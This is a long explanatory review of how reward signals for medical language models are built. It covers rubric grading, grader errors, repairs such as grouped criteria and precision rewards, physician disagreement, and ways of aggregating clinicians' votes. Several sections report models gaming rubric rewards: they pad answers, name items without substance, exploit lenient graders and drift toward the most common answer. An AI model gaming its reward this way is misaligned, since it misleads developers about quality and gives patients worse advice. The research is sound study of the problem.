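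The evidence from the specialists is also mixed. After correction, the differences in their scores were not quite significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.07 for reasoning and 0.06 for feasibility). When they chose directly between the two models, they preferred the baseline 66.2% of the time (p < 0.001), but one specialist preferred it in 77.5% of cases and the other in only 54%, so much of the result depends on one person. The weighted kappa for their scores was 0.05, but this exaggerates their disagreement. Nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s, which lowers kappa, and the two specialists were within a point of each other 93.7% of the time.

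The third option in each case was the plan that doctors had recorded, with reasoning drafted by GPT-4o and checked by specialists. It was the least popular, at 22.6%. The feasibility scores also had almost no relation to whether a model's dose or regimen matched the record. The specialists were probably judging how coherent the whole plan was, and evidently not whether it agreed with past treatment. These results support the claim that accuracy against records is a poor substitute for expert review, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning damages clinical reasoning.

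Training may have raised the reward by making the model favour the most common answer. Standard IVF made up 59% of the test cases, and the share of these that the model identified rose from 86.5% to 91.7%. For standard ICSI, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, the share fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. However, the model also improved on some rare types of genetic testing. Another possible explanation is that semen results, which matter for choosing ICSI, appeared only in free text.

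The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation. After one pass through the data, the model correctly identified the type of infertility in 92.2% of cases, but this fell to 53.6% after longer training.

### Exploiting the grader and the rubric

A rubric can reward sound reasoning as well as the right decision, but a model can exploit a rubric too. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways this happens. The grader may give credit that an answer has not earned, or may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

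To study mistakes by the grader, researchers trained a small model on 12,519 medical questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three of a set of leading models from different companies. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

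The weaker grader made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that were not stated in the answer, or accepted text that was only on the same topic as the criterion. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

Improving the grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

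Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how rubrics are weighted. In their data, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, and 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A physician can list the facts a good answer needs, but nobody can anticipate every possible error. Language models wrote these rubrics. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, but 76.1% of the weight was still on including things.

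*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the harm from rubric training using HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. A small model's score on the ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after rubric training, but its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. One of them required that the referral not be buried in text.

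The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to measure how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed it.

Suppose the rubric in the chest-pain example had six more criteria worth 2 points each, such as advising the person to list their current medicines. A short answer that calls for an ambulance and explains why would earn 15 of 27 points, or 0.56. A long answer that never mentions an ambulance but gives the explanation and meets all six added criteria would earn 17, or 0.63. Training would favour the long answer, even though the physician gave calling an ambulance more points than any other criterion.

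### Errors that no criterion covers

An answer can meet every important criterion in a rubric and still contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow and colleagues tested whether grading with rubrics detects such mistakes by adding a single error to an otherwise unchanged answer and grading both versions. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and failure to recognise an emergency. To check that the errors mattered, they had 12 reviewers, among them doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assess 117 pairs of answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, the reviewers judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

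On the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the original and altered answers most often tied. The researchers summarised the results as the probability that the original answer outscored the altered one, counting a tie as half. A perfect rubric would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably because it has so few criteria per question. GRPO treats two answers with the same reward alike, so training on these rubrics would often not discourage the error.

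On HealthBench, the original answer usually won for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Rubrics were better at catching mistakes that their writers could foresee, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They were poor at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these could change a patient's care. If a rubric requires the right drug but doesn't specify the dose, an answer that recommends a hundred times the correct dose still meets it.

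The choice of grader made less difference than the wording of the criteria. When two other models graded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs, ties were again the most common result. The graders differed most on generic criteria, such as whether an answer is accurate, because applying these depends on the grader's own medical knowledge. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, the gap between strong and weak graders narrowed as the criteria became more specific.

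### Repairs

As one repair, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of care, and giving points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the chest-pain example, the three original criteria could form one group worth 23 points and the six extras another worth 12. The short answer would then earn 23 of 35 points, or 0.66, and the long one that omits the ambulance would earn 0.34, which reverses their order. Each group also gets a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

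The table shows how the small model scored on the consensus criteria after different kinds of training.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Standard rubric reward | 26.0 |
| Standard reward, length limit halved | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 |
| Grader gives one score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 |
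| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 66.3 |

Limiting the length barely helped, so long answers were more a symptom than the cause. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and having the grader score the whole rubric at once did slightly better without regrouping. Neither restored the model's original score. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the score again, but only by stopping the model from learning much. Supervised fine-tuning did best by a wide margin, which fits the specialists' preference in the infertility study, but the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on a test of graduate-level science.

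A second repair penalises errors and padding that no criterion mentions. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, divide an answer into sentences and have a grader decide whether each is factually correct and whether it helps to meet a criterion. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that pass both checks. Recall, R, is the usual rubric score. The reward in the basic version is

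2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both are high. An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 in which a quarter of the sentences pass gets 0.38. An answer with 0.6 on both gets 0.60.

In a test on medical questions, a model trained on the standard rubric reward beat the untrained model in only 3.1% of comparisons. With the new reward it won 68.0%, and its answers were less than half as long. Adding two general criteria to the standard rubric, one for accuracy and one for necessity, raised the standard reward's win rate only to 4.3%. This is probably because a long answer almost never meets a requirement that every claim be correct, so the model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The new reward does give that credit, because it scores answers sentence by sentence.

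The method still depends on the rubric to decide what is necessary, so if the physician forgot to list an important warning, a correct sentence giving that warning counts as padding and lowers the reward. It also relies on the grader to recognise false statements. Farrow and colleagues tested an alternative in which a program searches for outside evidence on each claim. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, the program flagged about 78% of the added errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. With criteria written for known kinds of error, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence but often treated genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended.

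Using several graders helps with only one of the two problems that Mahmoud and colleagues identified. If a criterion counts as met only when three different models agree, an answer gets no credit when just one of them wrongly accepts it. But all three will miss whatever the rubric omits, which is why the panel preferred the worse answers when it used the rubric. Using three graders is also expensive because every criterion requires three calls to a leading model. A cheaper warning sign is the difference between how likely the trained model is to write the same answer with and without the rubric in its instructions. When this difference stopped shrinking, the panel's score was at its peak or within 100 training steps of it, so developers could use this sign to decide when to stop training.

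The most direct fix would be to bring physicians back during training to compare new answers with old ones, without knowing which is which, and write criteria for the faults they find. Ryu and colleagues tested an automated version in which a language model adds criteria at every step by comparing the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. This method won 10.6% of comparisons, better than the standard reward's 3.1% but far below 68.0%. Physicians might find faults that a language model misses, but they did not judge the trained models' answers in this study or in the other two experiments with rubric training.

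In all three experiments, language models did most of the physicians' work. They wrote the training rubrics, graded the answers and judged the final results. Ryu and colleagues also tried a reward based on comparisons, in which a language model, instead of a physician, compared each new answer with the untrained model's and gave 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The resulting model won 65.4% of its final comparisons, nearly as many as the model trained with the more elaborate reward, but it met fewer of the rubric's criteria (27.5% against 32.5%). A different language model judged those final comparisons, but on similar qualities, so the trained model may have won partly by learning to write answers that language models rate highly. Results also depend on which language model is the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge rated the untrained medical model above the rubric-trained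 one in 65.7% of comparisons and another did so in 93.6%.

Expert guidance makes a language model a better substitute for a human judge. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a test on 94 sets of medical questions and answers. With simple instructions, GPT-4o's scores were off by an average of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. Examples marked by experts reduced the error to 0.94, and detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. The judge also caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as an answer about asthma medication that included drugs that do not treat asthma. But an average error of 0.62 on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will work as a source of reward, because training steers a model towards the answers that the judge overrates.

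## How much clinicians disagree, and about what

Researchers usually check a language model judge by how closely it matches clinicians, and most rewards described so far also use clinicians' judgements as the standard. But clinicians often disagree with each other, and how a designer should handle this depends on why they disagree.

### Four reasons for a split

Suppose a 45-year-old writes that they have had mild chest pain since the morning, and a language model advises them to see their doctor the next day. One physician accepts this answer and another rejects it. There are four possible reasons:

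- Information is missing. The message doesn't mention whether exercise makes the pain worse, and each physician assumed something different.
- One physician is more skilled and noticed a warning sign that the other missed.
- Physicians are inconsistent. The one who rejected the answer might have accepted it on another day.
- They have different values or tolerance of risk. Both put the chance of a heart attack at 3%, but only one thinks this justifies an ambulance.

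If a physician considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, calling an ambulance is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heart attack exceeds 1%. For a physician who puts the ratio at 19, the threshold is 5%. The two would disagree about a patient with a 3% chance, although neither has made a medical mistake.

Skill is hard to separate from risk tolerance by looking at decisions alone. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia, using more than 4 million potential cases. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, differences in diagnostic accuracy explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* adds that radiologists seem to treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones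 diagnose more patients and look more cautious, though part of the difference is due to skill.

### Kappa, and why raw agreement can mislead

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. This can be high merely because one answer is very common. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same number of yes and no answers but assigned them to cases at random.

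*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners judged whether each of 60 animals' eyes was acceptable for breeding. Both said yes to 52 eyes, both said no to one, and they disagreed about seven. They agreed on 53 of 60, or 88%. But they said yes so often that they would have agreed on about 86% by chance, so

κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18

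The examiners agreed to reject only one eye and disagreed on seven others. If their 53 agreements had been 27 to accept and 26 to reject, raw agreement would still have been 88%, but kappa would have been 0.77.

A low kappa can therefore mean that raters disagree, or that the cases were too alike to show whether they agree. Verbal labels for kappa don't help much, because a value of 0.5 is "weak" on one common scale, while psychiatrists testing their diagnostic manual called it "good".

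### Biopsies and psychiatric interviews

Disagreement is common even when clinicians do familiar work. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies. Three leading specialists had first diagnosed every case separately, then agreed on a reference diagnosis. The table shows how often each group matched that diagnosis.

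| Reference diagnosis | 115 pathologists | Three specialists, before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal growth pattern | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth that is not cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75.3% | 90.3% |

Skill explains part of this, because pathologists who read fewer breast biopsies a week matched the reference less often. The specialists also had an advantage because they helped set the reference. Everyone saw only one slide per case, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement in ordinary practice is probably higher than 75%.

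Much of the disagreement about atypia probably arises because individual pathologists don't always reach the same diagnosis twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. Pathologists can be much more consistent when the task is narrower and they have just been trained for it. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged on two separate days whether the level of the protein PD-L1 in a tumour sample passed a set cut-off. Their answers changed for 4.1% of readings at one cut-off and 8.6% at another.

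In the trials reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), which tested the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression. It also varied between hospitals using the same criteria, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Unlike a slide, which is the same for every reader, a patient may tell two interviewers different things, so some of this disagreement comes from information that only one clinician had.

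### 60,896 judgements of medical answers

The largest study of disagreement about language model answers is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement was a yes or no on whether an answer met a criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 answer-criterion pairs across 34 criteria, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

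Borgohain and Mariathas measured how much the yes-or-no labels varied, then how much of that variance depended on the grader and the criterion.

| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were much stricter or more generous overall than the rest. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

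The remaining 81.8% includes ordinary differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the paper's model has no term for the individual case. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and physicians often agree about which. The paper nevertheless often treats the whole 81.8% as disagreement.

The published figures allow a rough split of the variance that the criterion doesn't explain into real differences between answers and disagreement about the same case. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). They actually agreed in 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. For yes-or-no labels like these, kappa is also roughly the share of variance that comes from differences between cases. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 percentage points, which leaves about 21 for real differences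 between answers. The other 61 points of the remaining variance are disagreement about the same case.

All four causes could contribute to those 61 points. Two physicians may have assumed different things about the patient, or one may have known more about the disease. A physician may be strict about one kind of advice and lenient about another, or might have graded the same answer differently the next day. The low figure for physicians measures only overall strictness, and a physician who is strict about safety but lenient about tone can still be average overall. The figure therefore doesn't show that values matter little.

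Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree about. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how much their physicians disagreed, and a program using features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones, but this is partly because answers were classed as borderline based on the same physicians' grades.

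Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. A separate group process had sorted the questions in 8,526 cases by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Type of question | Cases that split physicians | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
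| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

So physicians seem to agree on how a model should answer when the medical evidence is unsettled, perhaps because they agree that it should admit the uncertainty. They have more trouble agreeing when they don't know enough about the patient. However, the comparison does not adjust for which criterion they were grading. Criteria about whether a model asked for the right details may be harder to judge, and they probably come up more often when details are missing. A stronger test would add the missing details to the same questions and have physicians grade the answers again.

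The main limit on all these results is the small number of graders. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are ties that can't show which view is more common. Two graders also miss many disagreements. If 80% of all physicians would accept an answer and 20% would reject it, two chosen at random will still agree 68% of the time. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't measure how inconsistent each physician's own grading is. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but this is a guess based on the pathologists who re-read biopsies.

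### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Disagreement between clinicians carries over to the systems trained on their labels. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each had rated the same 60 patient snapshots from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as blood pressure and adrenaline dose. Their agreement was modest (kappa 0.383).

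The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive care dataset. Average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave intensive care alive (0.174) than for those about to die (0.267).

One of the consultants gave the middle rating, C, to 3.3% of patients, while another gave it to 36.7%. Models learned both sets of ratings well, which suggests that each consultant applied a fairly consistent rule, but the rules differed enough that kappa between the two models was 0.27.

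Still, 60 examples are very few for training a model, so some of the disagreement between models may have come from chance rather than from the consultants. The researchers attribute the inconsistency mainly to judgement, bias and noise, but missing information may also have contributed. Intensive care specialists later said they normally look at how a patient has changed over several hours, which a snapshot cannot show.

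Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested two ways of combining the ratings. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. A model trained on the majority vote of only those whose ratings were easiest to learn scored 0.438. The higher score doesn't show that those consultants were better doctors, because they had rated how ill each patient was, while the test counted a model as correct if it rated patients A in the hour before discharge and E in the hour before death. Ratings may also be easy to learn because they follow a simple rule, and a consultant who weighs several measurements together could be harder to imitate but more accurate.

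### When psychiatrists want different things

The clearest evidence of conflicting values comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 language model answers on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

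The lowest figure was for whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 out of 5 for this, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer got a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Neither was careless, and averaging their scores gives a 3 that represents neither view.

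The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts, where scores were an average of 0.60 points from the mean, than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where the average was 0.46. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists differed in how much risk they would accept and how directive they thought an AI should be. That is plausible, but the difference is small, and three raters are too few to distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. The paper also describes the scales for potential harm in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about limits found the answers the most harmful or the least.

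### Narrower questions

The three psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed on which answers met the criterion if it had been "tells the user that it is an AI". A study of Google's AI co-clinician, which holds medical consultations by video, offers some evidence that specific criteria like this improve agreement. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) had trainee doctors play patients and then score each consultation both on actions specific to the case, such as asking a patient with back pain about fever and intravenous drug use, and on general qualities such as empathy.

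In ten scenarios, two actors played the same patient. The researchers measured how closely the two actors agreed in ranking human doctors, the AI co-clinician and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement on case-specific scores ranged from 0.545 for triage to 0.915 for the total, and agreement on broad ratings ranged from −0.063 to 0.862. The median was 0.61 for the seven case-specific areas and 0.49 for the 14 broad ratings.

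Consistency between actors seems to depend most on whether they could observe what they were scoring. The most consistent broad rating was for asking about family history, and the least consistent was for addressing the patient's concerns. This evidence is limited because each actor had a separate conversation, in which the systems may have behaved differently, and ten scenarios are too few for precise estimates. The specific items also revealed problems that the broad ratings did not. For example, the AI co-clinician came close to the doctors on broad ratings of its treatment plans but missed more warning signs than they did.

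However, specific criteria don't settle disagreements about values. The psychiatrists could agree on whether an answer mentions that it comes from an AI and still disagree about whether it should. Whoever writes the criterion decides that question before grading starts, so high agreement between graders can hide the dispute.

### Does agreement limit measurable accuracy?

Researchers often treat the rate at which experts agree as the highest accuracy a system can be shown to have. On this view, if two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, no system can be shown to be more than 77.5% accurate. Borgohain and Mariathas also describe physician disagreement as a structural ceiling on performance.

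A system can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each physician independently reaches the right verdict on 80% of yes-or-no cases. Two physicians agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68% of cases. A system that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. Two simulated raters applied the same rule with random errors, and the kappa between them was 0.16. A model trained on their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with each rater because it learned the rule without copying the errors. Even when the raters used different thresholds, models usually agreed with them more than the raters agreed with each other, because the models learned a compromise between the thresholds.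 Models were more likely to fall below the raters' level of agreement when they lacked information that the raters had used.

A system's agreement with physicians still has a limit, but it is higher than physicians' agreement with each other and depends on the labels. If physicians are right 80% of the time, as in the example, even a perfect system would match only 80% of one physician's verdicts on average. If three physicians vote, the majority is right 90% of the time, and with five it is right 94% of the time. In HealthBench, a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and one of the two verdicts in every split would agree with about 89% of the labels. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the grader, matches physicians about as well as they match each other, but that doesn't mean it has reached the limit.

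A model can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other without having better judgement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts had a kappa of 0.40 on one quality, while language model judges reached at least 0.63 with the average of the experts' scores. The paper warns that averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation, so the comparison does not show that the models judged better. A model can also score well by learning the habits of the people who labelled the data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that beat the usual agreement between experts on EEG recordings because one team had labelled the whole dataset. A reward model trained and tested on a few physicians' labels could look accurate for the same reason.

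Adding physicians raises the limit only if their errors are independent. If they all make the same mistake, they will agree perfectly and mark a correct answer as wrong. If half prefer a cautious answer and half a less cautious one, no verdict can match the preference of more than half, however many vote.

### Which disagreements can be removed

Missing information is the easiest cause to reduce, because developers can add details to a case or let physicians mark it as impossible to judge. If cases with missing context or ambiguous wording split physicians only as often as cases with no uncertainty, splits in that part of HealthBench would fall by about 31%, taking the overall rate from 19% to 13%. This is a best case, since it assumes that missing information explains the whole difference. Real patients also leave things out, so a training set with only complete cases would give a model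 no practice in asking for missing details. A criterion for an incomplete case can name the question the model should ask.

Inconsistency shrinks when several physicians grade each case, or when one physician grades it several times. Developers could measure inconsistency by asking physicians to regrade a few hundred cases they graded some weeks earlier, which would also show whether extra graders are worth paying for.

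Majority opinion can't reliably correct for differences in skill because, as with suppression bias, most of the clinicians can share the same gap in knowledge. If no later diagnosis shows who was right, developers have to rely on training, relevant experience or discussion between specialists.

Better cases cannot remove disagreements about values. If physicians know the same facts and still differ over how much risk is acceptable, asking more physicians gives a more precise estimate of how the profession is divided, but someone still has to decide how to account for each side in the reward.

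## Turning conflicting judgements into one reward

Suppose ten clinicians read the chart of a patient with worsening pneumonia. Six prefer early intubation, which means putting a tube into the windpipe now and connecting the patient to a ventilator. Four prefer to wait and see whether the patient improves on oxygen. RLHF turns this split into a policy in two steps:

1. The Bradley–Terry model finds the reward gap that predicts a 60% preference for early intubation. This requires exp(−gap) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
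2. If the starting model recommends both plans equally often, the trained policy favours early intubation by exp(gap/β) to 1. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy recommends early intubation about 98% of the time.

| Clinicians who prefer early intubation | Reward gap | Policy recommends it, β = 1 | Policy recommends it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
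| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

As in the chest-pain example, the fitted reward is the same whether ten clinicians are all mildly unsure or split into two firmly opposed camps. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward fitted to several groups reflects the average of their preferences, weighted by group size. Here that average is 60% in favour of early intubation in both cases. A policy that nearly always intubates early will bother nobody much if everyone is unsure, but if there are two camps, four clinicians in ten will object to almost every recommendation.

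Language models seem to answer consistently even where doctors are split. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians. The researchers also put each dilemma ten times to each of 12 language models. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and the models were no less consistent where the physicians were more divided. The study doesn't show that reward training caused this consistency, but the calculation above would predict it for a small β.

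### Voting and discussion

The simplest remedy is to take a majority vote on each case and train on the winning judgement. In the intubation case this makes matters worse, because it replaces a 6–4 split with a single verdict for early intubation and discards the evidence of disagreement. The verdict also depends on who votes. If 60% of all clinicians prefer early intubation, a random panel of three will still have a majority for waiting 35% of the time, and a panel of nine will 27% of the time.

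Voting works better on factual questions, where independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Even there, the choice of labels can matter a lot. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes two versions of a tool for recognising visual patterns in a common skin cancer, one trained on a single dermatologist's labels and the other on consensus labels. The two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of test images. Majority labels can also be a poor test of the finished system. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, scoring against the majority may not distinguish an expert from someone labelling at random.

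In a panel discussion, clinicians first judge a case separately, then explain their reasons to each other and try to agree. This can resolve a disagreement that arose because one clinician overlooked a blood result, but not one that arose because information is missing. For example, a photograph of a patient's skin may not contain enough information for a diagnosis (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*). Discussion also has limits when people want different things. The three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers still agreed poorly after a session to align their scoring. A panel can also reach agreement because junior members defer to a senior one, so developers should keep each clinician's separate verdict as well as the final one.

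### Estimating who is reliable

A vote counts everyone equally, although some clinicians are better judges than others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the correct answers and each rater's reliability together, without knowing either in advance:

1. Make a first guess at the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their votes with those answers.
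3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more influence to the votes of reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For step 3, the probability that the correct answer is k is proportional to

π(k) × C₁(k, v₁) × C₂(k, v₂) × C₃(k, v₃) × …

where π(k) is how common answer k is, and C₁(k, v₁) is the probability that the first rater votes v₁ when the correct answer is k.

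Suppose an X-ray has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia before anyone reads it. One radiologist is right 90% of the time and says yes. Two others are right 60% of the time and say no. The product for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for no it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of pneumonia is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, although the majority said no.

The method records different kinds of error separately, so it can allow for a radiologist who rarely misses pneumonia but often raises false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated votes about shop products, where it recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the raters was deliberately unhelpful. Each simulated rater made mistakes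 independently, as the method assumes.

Clinicians' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If two radiologists learned the same bad habit from the same teacher, their agreement will make both look reliable. Some images are also harder than others, so several readers will misread the same one. Simulated data can leave this out, as in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), a study of skin disease. No public set of individual dermatologists' readings was available for its images, so the researchers generated nine artificial opinions per image from a table of typical confusions. Every image of a given condition had the same chance of each error, however clear or blurred it was.

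The method also needs a sensible starting point because, like the competence scores that Shejole and colleagues use, it can mistake good raters for bad ones and vice versa. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applies the method to comments in computer code, anchors it with 400 human-labelled examples. In medicine, cases with a later confirmed diagnosis could serve as the anchor. Using one outstanding clinician as the standard is less promising. Sylolypavan and colleagues looked for such a "super expert" among 11 intensive care consultants, and their results suggest that there may not always be one.

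All this assumes that a correct answer exists. Suppose the six clinicians who favour early intubation put survival first in every case, and the four who would wait put comfort first. Over 100 cases where those aims conflict, the majority always sides with survival, so the algorithm will estimate that the six are always right and the four always wrong. It can reverse the votes of a rater who is always wrong, so it will count all ten votes as evidence for the survival option and give that option near certainty, even though the clinicians were split 60–40 over values.

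Weighting by skill can therefore help when clinicians disagree about facts, such as whether the patient will tire within the hour, but when they disagree about values, it gives some clinicians' values more influence than others'. The same is true of the clinician capability weights used with overrides. A developer could ask clinicians about the patient's prognosis and about acceptable risk separately, and weight only the prognosis answers by skill.

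### Rewards with a spread

Even an unweighted vote leaves out how much each clinician cares. If the six who voted for early intubation each gain one point of value from it and the four who voted to wait each lose five, the average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so waiting is better on average even though intubation wins the vote 6–4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The missing information is one kind of hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model.

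They also prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the others. This can produce surprising results once there are more than two options. Add a ventilator mask as a third choice:

| Clinicians | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
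|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Intubate early | Wait | Mask |
| Four | Wait | Mask | Intubate early |

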